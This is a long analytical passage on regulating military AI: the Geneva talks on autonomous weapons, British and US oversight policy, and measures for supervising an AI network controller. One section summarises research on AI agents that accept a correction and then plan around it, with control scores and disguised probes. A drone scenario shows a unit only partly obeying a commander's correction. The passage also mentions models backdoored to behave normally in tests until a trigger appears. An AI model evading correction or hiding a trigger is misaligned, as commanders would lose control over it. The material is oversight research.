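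In 2023 the members asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate elements of a possible agreement. The group met for 30 days over three years and worked from a "rolling text" that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

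### How the talks define an autonomous weapon

The last rolling text, dated June 2026, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons combined with "functionally integrated technological components that can identify, select, and engage a target" (quoted in Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*). The system must be able to do this "without intervention by a human operating the system".

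Delegations argued over single words, removing "identify" in May 2025 and restoring it that December. Aurel Sari, a law professor, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the word should be removed because selecting a target already includes identifying it. Listing identification separately might let a state claim that a weapon isn't autonomous because a person nominally helped identify the target, even though the machine chose what to attack.

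Many delegations also wanted to delete "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* summarises their argument that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of it, and that the law of war doesn't classify weapons by lethality. The word stayed, but the 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) made it nearly irrelevant by including systems that only injure people or destroy objects.

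The definition in the September report depends on what a system "is capable of". Before the adoption, In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that neither the purpose of the design nor the system's primary function matters, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. This is stricter than Directive 3000.09's test of intended use for semi-autonomous weapons. A loitering munition that can find and attack tanks by itself would count as autonomous under this definition even if its users always required an operator's approval. It is less clear whether a munition would count if it needs a software update to unlock that capability.

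The chair also clarified, in line with the American approach, that a weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning the attack have chosen a specific group of targets, but not if they have chosen only a class of target.

### The clauses on human judgment and control

The December text states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. GGE on LAWS lists measures by which states should ensure it:

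- a responsible chain of command, including "assessment of legal obligations by a human";
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can carry out by itself;
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
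- a defined perimeter for the weapon's operation, and use only against military objects.

None of these measures requires a person to approve each attack. The commander who releases a tested weapon for an hour over waters containing only warships could comply with all of them. The clauses are still more specific than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", because they list the variables a commander has to limit.

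The chair's June text kept the requirement of human judgment and control, but the final week of talks weakened the result. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before adoption. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility on human judgment.

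The word order also seems to have changed. In a statement on the paragraphs agreed that day, Türkiye's delegate referred to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the group to link "human" to both nouns. Otherwise, a government could argue that only the judgment has to be human and that software may exercise the control. Türkiye also stated that these phrases create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

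### Software under the Geneva definition

A stand-alone program that nominates a fuel depot as a target is outside the definition because it doesn't include a weapon and can't attack unless a person acts on its output. Sari distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support tools by the weapons' ability to select a target without human intervention.

The words "functionally integrated" might bring some targeting software under the definition. A program that nominates targets, linked to a launcher that fires unless an officer cancels, would probably qualify, because the chance to cancel doesn't change what the combination can do. A headquarters could avoid the definition by making the launcher wait for approval, even if the officer approves everything within a second.

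A network controller is usually further outside these rules. When it drops the wide view of the depot, it affects what the officer sees but doesn't select a target. In a kill web, however, the controller might choose which weapon receives a target. If that weapon then fires without approval, the controller is arguably an integrated component of an autonomous weapon.

The definition also limits the safeguard against automation bias. Under the December text, states should take measures against this bias for autonomous weapons, but the text doesn't cover decision-support software, where the bias is at least as dangerous.

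### SIPRI's comparison and its three options

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published Blanchard and Bruun's report partly to help diplomats decide whether decision support belongs in these talks. Blanchard and Bruun find that autonomous weapons and decision-support systems both have the reliability problems of AI and change the human role in targeting. The distinction between them can also be unclear in practice, depending on how a force uses the software.

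The legal concern with an autonomous weapon is whether its users can foresee and control the weapon's effects, while the concern with decision support is whether people rely too heavily on a machine when making their own legal assessments. Blanchard and Bruun add that decision support raises issues outside the law of war, including under human rights law.

Blanchard and Bruun say states could include decision support in the existing efforts on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for it, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between decision support and autonomous weapons could justify any of the three, so the choice depends on political and institutional willingness. They recommend that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed, draw on lessons from the weapons talks about oversight and accountability, and commission research on issues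 that have been neglected in those talks.

The events of 2026 make the first option less attractive. The CCW's members needed three years to agree on a non-binding text about weapons, and adding software that doesn't fire weapons would give opponents more to object to. A separate process could start with narrower questions, such as what an officer must be able to check before accepting a nomination, but it would lack the CCW's experience and established membership. Taking no specific approach would leave the matter to voluntary declarations and general law.

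### The November review conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026. The CCW's members gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not give the group a mandate to negotiate a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

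The conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The same article reports that most countries supported a legally binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. That is true, but any member can block one in 2028, just as in 2026.

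Many states support a treaty. In October, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. A group of states had already argued in a working paper, CCW (2025), that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. They favour a two-tier approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Austria argued in September that without common rules, each country would interpret the law differently and so weaken it.

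Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Türkiye doesn't want the group's work to become a step towards a binding treaty. The United States, like Russia, prefers national guidelines. At the preparatory meeting, the United Kingdom and China supported continuing the talks within the CCW but didn't call for a treaty.

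Russia's claim about existing law is partly right, since an indiscriminate attack is illegal with any weapon. But if each state chooses its own form of control, other states can't easily tell whether that control is adequate. A treaty could set a common test, although it would be weaker if the countries with the most advanced weapons stayed out.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty with two further rules. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC can hardly imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't put civilians, or wounded or surrendering soldiers, at serious risk.

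The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Many other objects are military targets only while an army uses them. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry civilians by the time a weapon finds it. The rule would probably also prohibit an autonomous attack on a civilian fuel depot that supplies the enemy's tanks, but an officer could still order an ordinary strike on the depot after a program nominated it as a target.

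### Declarations that cover more than weapons

Three sets of documents apply to military AI in general. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and issued the current text that November. The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, and the second, in Seoul, produced the *Blueprint for Action* in September 2024. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI and international security.

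| Document | Scope | On human responsibility | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | Weapons, decision support, intelligence and even payroll software | Use within "a responsible human chain of command and control"; senior oversight of high-consequence uses | More than 50 states, but not China or Russia |
| REAIM Blueprint | AI applications across the military domain | "Appropriate human involvement"; accountability can't pass to machines | About 60 states, including the United States but not China |
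| Resolution 79/239 | AI in the military domain, throughout its life cycle | Affirms that international law applies; sets no test for human control | 159 states in favour, with Russia and North Korea against |

None of the three is legally binding. A state that breaks the Political Declaration may embarrass itself, but no court or inspector can make it comply. The General Assembly can recommend rules to its members but can't impose them. A follow-up resolution in 2025 mainly arranged informal discussions in Geneva.

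The Political Declaration is the clearest of them on software. It covers decision support explicitly and calls for training that helps users understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias. A target-nomination program is almost certainly covered. An AI network controller is covered too, but the declaration's supporters could disagree about whether routing is a "high-consequence" use that needs senior oversight. The first version, from February 2023, contained the promise about actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions, which the November text left out.

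Support for the summits has weakened. China endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but not the Seoul document. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The broader texts cover the AI used for command, targeting support and networks, but the armed forces most likely to use it at scale have made few lasting commitments under them.

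### Precautions in attack

Binding rules that don't mention technology also apply to targeting software. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take feasible precautions to avoid or minimise civilian harm, and refrain from attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

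Sari divides verification into four tasks. For the fuel depot, the attacker must collect information about the building, judge whether that information is reliable, decide whether the depot is legally a military objective, and confirm that the building being targeted is that depot. A nomination program may do most of the first task and influence the rest, but the people who plan or decide on the attack still have the duty to verify. An officer who has an hour and another source available, but approves after 20 seconds without checking that source, may well have failed to do what was feasible.

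The duty is weaker where a network controller has removed the evidence. It may not have been feasible for the officer to check a video feed that nobody knew was missing. The signals officer who set the feed's value weeks earlier probably didn't plan or decide on the attack. Commanders would be easier to fault if they knew that the network could hide such evidence and kept relying on it without a warning on the display.

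Lawyers disagree about how much of this work an autonomous weapon may do. According to the Lieber Institute article, the ICRC holds that people must make the legal assessments before activating the weapon, and that these "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Sari objects that nobody can confirm an individual target that the weapon has not yet found. The crew of a Harpy can decide beforehand that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and load a library of their signals, but the munition itself matches a particular transmitter to that library. Sari argues that if all verification had to happen before launch, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself does not accept.

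Sari has a good point about verification, but it doesn't easily apply to the judgment of civilian harm. He acknowledges that current systems can't weigh that harm against military advantage. One of his solutions is for the weapon to call off any attack that would require this judgment. Another is to return the decision to a person, along with the sensor data, but he thinks this would defeat the purpose of an autonomous weapon.

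Decision support avoids this problem because a person can check the individual target after the machine has picked it. Human verification therefore has a clear legal role in the systems that the Geneva definition leaves out.

### Article 36 and software that fires nothing

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state to review "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" before adopting it, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. If "means or method" includes targeting software, every party to the protocol already has to review that software.

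"Means" is the weaker basis. Lawyers commonly use the word for weapons and the equipment used with them to carry out attacks. Like the directive's term "weapon system", it fits a fire-control computer more easily than a headquarters program. If everything that informs an attack counted as a means of warfare, maps, binoculars and telephones would count too, and reviewers would spend most of their time on equipment that raises no legal question.

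"Method" fits better, because it refers to how a force conducts hostilities. A procedure like the one reported for Lavender, in which officers review people above a threshold score before an attack, is a way of fighting, and judging its legality requires examining both the program's errors and the officers' review. Lowering the threshold changes the method even if the program stays the same, so there is a good case for a new legal review when commanders do this.

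On this reading, the phone-count program that signaled when Israeli commanders could strike would also need review if commanders used it to estimate civilian harm. A network controller usually would not need review, but if an army's procedure lets officers approve strikes based on whatever video the controller sends, a review of that procedure should include how the controller ranks the feeds.

This reading is plausible but not settled, and its practical effect may be limited. A program that recommends targets is rarely illegal in every circumstance, because people can check its output. A review would therefore tend to approve the software subject to conditions, such as a minimum standard of verification, but commanders might not follow those conditions later. States also don't have to publish their reviews.

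The United States, Israel and Türkiye are also not parties to the protocol, so they have no treaty obligation under Article 36. The US directive requires legal reviews, but these again cover software only if it is part of a weapon.

### What the public objects to

Campaigners have drawn attention to autonomous weapons with the phrase "killer robots", and public opinion partly matches their focus. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States in January 2026.

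Respondents rated six uses of military AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each group, the AI supported a decision in one use, acted with a human in the loop in another, and acted autonomously in the third. Support was consistently higher for non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries. Otherwise, respondents did not distinguish much between the uses.

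The best predictor of support across all six uses was whether someone thought AI in general was beneficial. People with hawkish views on foreign policy were also more supportive. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for fully autonomous lethal force. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may regard military AI as a strategic necessity.

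Respondents rated general categories, not particular review procedures, so a government would be overstating these results if it cited them as public consent to AI-supported targeting whenever a person approves each strike. Someone who accepts lethal AI with a human in the loop may be picturing an officer who studies the evidence, and might answer differently about one who has 20 seconds and no access to the underlying intelligence.

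## Oversight without approving each decision

An army can give an officer more time to study a nominated target, but no one could approve each route change by a network controller that makes many every second. People can still govern such a controller through rules on how they design, test, monitor and withdraw it. Britain's Ministry of Defence has made such rules mandatory for most of its AI, while the Pentagon's closest equivalent is a memo.

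### Britain's rules for dependable AI

The British policy is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). Its main part, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to a system from the first idea until disposal. It covers AI used in command and control, software that recognises objects in surveillance images, and decision support such as tools that develop courses of action. It also covers language models used in personnel work, but not search engines, predictive text or low-risk office tools.

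The policy doesn't mention network controllers, but the ministry says its list of examples isn't definitive, and a controller that learns how to assign links would almost certainly be covered. A controller with fixed rules might be covered too, because the ministry counts expert systems as AI. The policy isn't limited to software that fires weapons, although AI that contributes to physical attacks gets special attention.

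The ministry requires an ethical risk rating for every use of AI, based on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The rating determines who must approve the project.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The part of the ministry responsible for the project |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as its investment committee |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent under secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |

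Teams rate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose developers rate as severe the risk that a controller could hide signs of civilians from officers who approve strikes. They add a warning for missing video and lower the rating to moderate, so the project no longer goes to the second permanent under secretary. If the warning then fails under jamming, the project will have avoided senior review because of a safeguard that didn't work.

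Every major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its projects have proper ethical assurance. UK Defence Journal reports that all of them have done so, citing the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). When developers hand a system over to its users, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk of using it. Each organisation's board also sends the second permanent under secretary a yearly statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

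The standard for human involvement is "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles similarly call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. For every agreed use of a system, the British policy requires a statement of where people are involved and who is accountable. If the use changes, the ministry must re-examine both. The policy doesn't require a person to approve each action.

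The policy only recommends some protections that would help an officer reviewing AI advice. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for good practice. Teams "must" monitor how well a system performs, but they "should" identify other sources of information for an operator who receives AI advice, and an expert "should" check AI output that supports risky decisions. A British unit could arguably follow every mandatory rule and still let an officer approve targets from a single screen.

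The ministry describes the policy as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the tools for carrying it out were still in development in 2024. Teams that can't meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the additional risk.

### British policy on choosing targets in 2026

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that some British officials wanted human involvement in selecting and engaging targets to become optional. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but indicated that machines might make targeting decisions themselves in exceptional circumstances, according to *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026), a blog post that quotes the article. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes one official as arguing that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

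The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan* followed on 30 June. MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), an article on an aviation website, reports that under the plan at least some future weapons will make targeting decisions without a person authorising each strike. This description is secondhand, so the exact commitment is uncertain. If it is accurate, the plan departs from what Carns said he always says, but not necessarily from JSP 936, because a commander's limits on where and when a weapon may attack could count as context-appropriate human involvement.

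In *Autonomous military targeting*, an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the plans and the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. That failure would weaken any policy based on monitoring, because the ministry can't tell whether a targeting system is becoming less accurate if it doesn't know whom its strikes have killed.

The British Army has a prototype network, Project Asgard, that uses AI to identify and prioritise targets and suggest weapons. The head of the Army said it had cut a process that took hours or days to seconds or minutes. A human is in the loop for now, but Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* cites a press report that Asgard can technically run without human oversight. Removing human approval might therefore require only a policy change.

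According to *DefTech and the DIP*, a summary by the industry association techUK, the investment plan also promises new policy frameworks on "Dependable AI" and "Responsible Use of AI". These frameworks could turn JSP 936's recommendations into requirements or loosen the existing requirements. The plan provides £740 million until 2030 for the Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to connect sensors with weapons.

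### The Pentagon's tenets and the GAO audit

In a 2021 memo, the Pentagon set out six tenets of responsible AI, which stress oversight across the department, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the tenets also apply to AI that isn't part of a weapon, but they have less force than a directive. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of the Pentagon's practice for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

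The GAO published the review on 14 October 2026. It had surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects, out of more than 300 in the department, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance data. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, gives the main results:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
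- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage, when a missing monitoring plan is less worrying. Even so, the GAO's figures show that a team can start building military AI without aligning its requirements with the tenets. The GAO selected the projects, so the 40 percent figure may not hold for the Pentagon's AI as a whole.

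The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which should help these teams, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI strategy were incomplete in April. The division's working council, where parts of the department share solutions, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Four of those parts told the GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap.

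The GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter with defined duties and a meeting schedule, and that it address the staff shortage. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the GAO warned the council could stall again without a charter, leaving the Pentagon slow to resolve problems such as conflicting interpretations of its guidance. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations, but its officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. By 22 October, the Pentagon had carried out neither recommendation.

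In January, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That argument could be reasonable for software that schedules truck repairs, but it is much weaker for software that nominates targets, because nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building.

### The September hearing

In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times. She questioned whether a person supervising several AI systems can recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it does harm.

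Joseph Chapa, an ethicist and former officer, told members that policymakers should consider more than a system's degree of autonomy. He wanted them to ask whether the system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether people can audit its decisions afterwards. For a network controller, these questions are more useful than asking how autonomous it is, since a controller has to act by itself to be useful. But Chapa warned that some AI systems may be difficult to audit.

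A strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows how hard it is to establish AI's role in an attack without a public audit. The strike killed at least 168 people on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign, according to UN and Iranian officials. US military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had helped identify the school as a target, but the Pentagon has not released its findings. The school was part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016, so an analyst using an old map could have mistaken it for a military site without any AI.

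Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties include whether AI was involved. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wanted the Pentagon to check after operations whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets. Both proposals need data that the Pentagon may no longer be collecting. In May, its inspector general found that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm and had stopped funding a platform for managing the data.

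### Proposals for targeting software and AI agents

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. They recommend naming one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. They also call for mandatory legal reviews and for logs that include a readable record of the model's reasoning. They suggest that purchasing requirements include the faithfulness of these records, because a model's written explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

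They also recommend that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. With 1,000 nominations, six stages and ten minutes per review, that would take 1,000 hours. A large staff could manage this for planned strikes, and the repeated reviews would give several people a chance to spot the same mistake. Such reviews would not help with a network controller, which doesn't generate targets.

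Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, addresses AI agents, which can formally accept a correction and then plan around it. The paper proposes measuring human control continuously instead of treating it as either present or absent. Its six measurements each range from 0 to 1 and cover:

- how closely the agent's understanding of an instruction matches what the operator meant;
- how much a correction changes the agent's behaviour, compared with the intended change;
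- how close the agent's beliefs are to the operator's assessment;
- how much of a budget for irreversible actions is left;
- how recently the operator confirmed an update on the agent's state;
- what share of a group of agents still respond and behave coherently.

The overall Control Quality Score (CQS) is the lowest of the six:

CQS = min(n1, n2, n3, n4, n5, n6)

Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, a person must authorise each action, and below 0.2 the agents switch to a predefined safe behaviour. Separate controls enforce these limits so that an agent can't plan around them. The system also checks whether the agents still respond by sending probes, which are small, harmless corrections that look like routine commands.

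In Sahoo's invented scenario, eight drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false data about a valuable target. The commander tells them to disregard it, but one drone moves only 40 percent of its sensor time elsewhere. The six measurements become 0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80 and 1.0. The score is the lowest of these, 0.58, so the drones can no longer take irreversible actions. The average, 0.78, would have let the mission continue with closer monitoring.

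The scenario's final score of 0.86 doesn't follow from the paper's own definitions. The drone has already used 29 percent of its budget for irreversible actions, and the budget doesn't refill on its own, so the score can rise to 0.86 only if the commander has reset the budget or more than doubled it. If commanders can do that whenever a mission runs short, the budget does little to limit irreversible actions.

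The belief measurement is a bigger problem because it uses the operator's view as the standard. If an agent correctly reports civilians at a depot and the operator disagrees, the score falls, and the operator might reset the agent's beliefs. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the Vincennes similarly rejected a correct identification.

A network controller needs another approach, because a person can't authorise each of its actions even when the score is low. Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, suggested in 2023 that people could exercise "meaningful human command" through instructions written in advance. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients specify the treatment they want in case they later can't decide. A commander would likewise decide beforehand, with time to think and take legal advice, what a system may do when events move too fast for a person to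 decide.

A related argument is that a system acting without supervision can still carry out its user's wishes, as an executor does for someone who has died. But an executor can recognise a situation that the will didn't foresee and ask a court for guidance. A controller that drops the video of a bus may be following its instructions exactly, even though the person who wrote them would have wanted the opposite in that situation.

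### Six measures for a network controller

Suppose a controller makes ten routing changes a second, or 36,000 an hour, on the link to a headquarters that is considering a strike on the fuel depot. Six measures could give people some control over these changes without anyone approving them individually.

| Measure | Who acts, and when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's priorities | The commander, with signals and legal staff, before an operation and when the mission changes | Hours of staff time |
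| Minimum service for civilian-protection data | Defence officials set it before fielding; the controller applies it constantly | Capacity that other feeds can't use |
| Notice of a dropped feed | Engineers build it in; the officer checks it before approving a strike | Some delayed strikes and more warnings to read |
| Logs | The controller records each change; analysts study samples regularly and investigators use the logs after incidents | Analysts' time |
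| Adversarial testing | Independent testers, before fielding and after major updates | Later fielding |
| Safe fallback | Engineers design it; the controller or signals staff switch to it when something goes wrong | A less efficient network and regular practice |

*Commander's priorities* would catch a mismatch between the mission and the values a signals officer chose weeks earlier. Before a strike near a town, for example, the commander might move the wide view of the area up the list. This fails if the commander marks every feed as urgent, because the software then has to choose between them. It can also fail when a link loses bandwidth and the priorities combine in ways nobody expected.

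A commander might also rank civilian data low. *Minimum service* prevents that because only officials outside the unit can change it. In the earlier bandwidth example, reserving the full 5 Mbit/s for the wide view on a 10 Mbit/s link would leave too little room for the close video, which the officer also needs. Reserving 1 Mbit/s for a coarser wide view would leave room for the close video and the positions of friendly forces, but not for the map updates. The guarantee fails if jamming cuts the link below 1 Mbit/s. Even with the wide view, the officer could fail to see the bus because the picture is too coarse or thirty seconds old.

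*Notice of a dropped feed* is the measure most likely to save the passengers, because it reaches the officer before the strike. The officer's display, rather than the controller, should generate the notice, since a broken link could also block a notice sent by the controller. The display can check the age of the latest picture from each feed and mark any feed that has gone stale. This would catch feeds lost to jamming, a crashed drone or a damaged cable, as well as feeds the controller dropped.

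Feeds may disappear and return within a second, so the display might wait five seconds before warning the officer. Even then, officers who get forty warnings a day will probably start dismissing them. The army could require an officer to postpone a planned strike while a necessary feed is missing, or to record a reason for going ahead. Somebody also has to decide beforehand which feeds are necessary, because the display can't flag a missing feed that it wasn't set up to check.

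*Logs* come too late to protect the first bus but may protect the next one. They would show whether the officer had received the wide view. At 500 bytes per change, the controller would produce 18 megabytes of logs an hour, which would take only 0.04 Mbit/s to send. But nobody can read 864,000 entries a day, so analysts would need software to find patterns, such as strikes that officers approved while the wide view was missing. The logs would be of little use if the army never found out which strikes harmed civilians.

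In *adversarial testing*, testers look for faults that an enemy could exploit. They would jam links, feed the controller false measurements and flood the network with traffic marked as urgent. In the bandwidth example, they might find that an enemy can make the wide view disappear by reducing the link from 9 to 8 Mbit/s.

Testers can't try every combination of conditions, though. Four feeds that can each be on or off, 20 link capacities and 10 kinds of jamming make 3,200 combinations, which take 53 hours to test at a minute each. With 20 feeds, testing every combination would take about 400 years. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that an enemy could tamper with an AI model so that it behaves normally in tests and changes its behaviour only when given a particular trigger.

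*Safe fallback* is harder for a network than for a drone, which can fly home. Shutting down a network cuts off every feed, so the fallback has to keep data moving more simply, for instance along fixed routes in a fixed order of priority. This would limit the damage if the controller crashed or stopped responding to corrections. But fixed routes are easier to jam, and an enemy might trigger the fallback on purpose. Staff who rarely practise with it could also misunderstand what the network is doing, much as the director near Karbala misunderstood what a ready launcher would do.

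JSP 936 already requires measures close to several of these. It calls for limits on a system's behaviour, monitoring during use, analysis of how adversaries could interfere, and demonstrations that the system behaves safely outside the conditions it was designed for. It doesn't specifically require a notice about missing data or a minimum service for data that protects civilians.

### Does this replace decisions with paperwork?

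A critic could object that these measures replace a person's judgment with paperwork. The GAO audit supports this objection. The Pentagon had a set of tenets, a long strategy and a council, but three of ten officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems. The yearly statements that JSP 936 requires could easily become a formality too.

For a network controller, however, the measures don't take a decision away from anyone. No one previously approved 36,000 routing changes an hour, and the officer still decides whether to strike.

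Documents are also useful if they contain claims that a test could disprove. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which addresses the Pentagon's use of AI, organises the evidence for a system around explicit "assurance claims". "Human involvement is appropriate" would be too vague to test. A better claim would be that the display marks a missing wide view within five seconds in at least 99 of 100 jamming tests. Testers can count the failures, as long as the Pentagon employs enough testers and lets them report bad results.

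The objection is much stronger where such rules would replace a decision that people can make well. The September hearing opened with the example of Nick Ellison, a US Army squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. His patrol came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. Ellison made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. It is hard to imagine an instruction written in advance that would have covered the panic Ellison saw. A controller's speed is a good reason to let it make routing choices without human approval, but it doesn't justify attacking people without that approval when there is time to get it.

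### Would all military software count as a weapon?

Another objection is that rules this broad would treat all military software as weaponry. That is a reasonable worry about proposals to widen the definition of a weapon, such as CSIS's, but JSP 936 avoids the problem because it applies whether or not a system is a weapon. It covers both personnel software and target recognition, but the ministry expects teams to apply it in proportion to each system's nature and maturity.

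Broad coverage still leaves reviewers little time for each system. If the three people in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division split 300 projects, they would have about two working days a year for each. With all ten posts filled, they would have about seven. Project teams do much of the work themselves, but outside reviewers would still have to focus their detailed reviews on a small share of the systems.

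Officials could apply the six measures only to network links that carry data used to approve strikes. They would have to keep the list of those links up to date, because a link's traffic can change from day to day.
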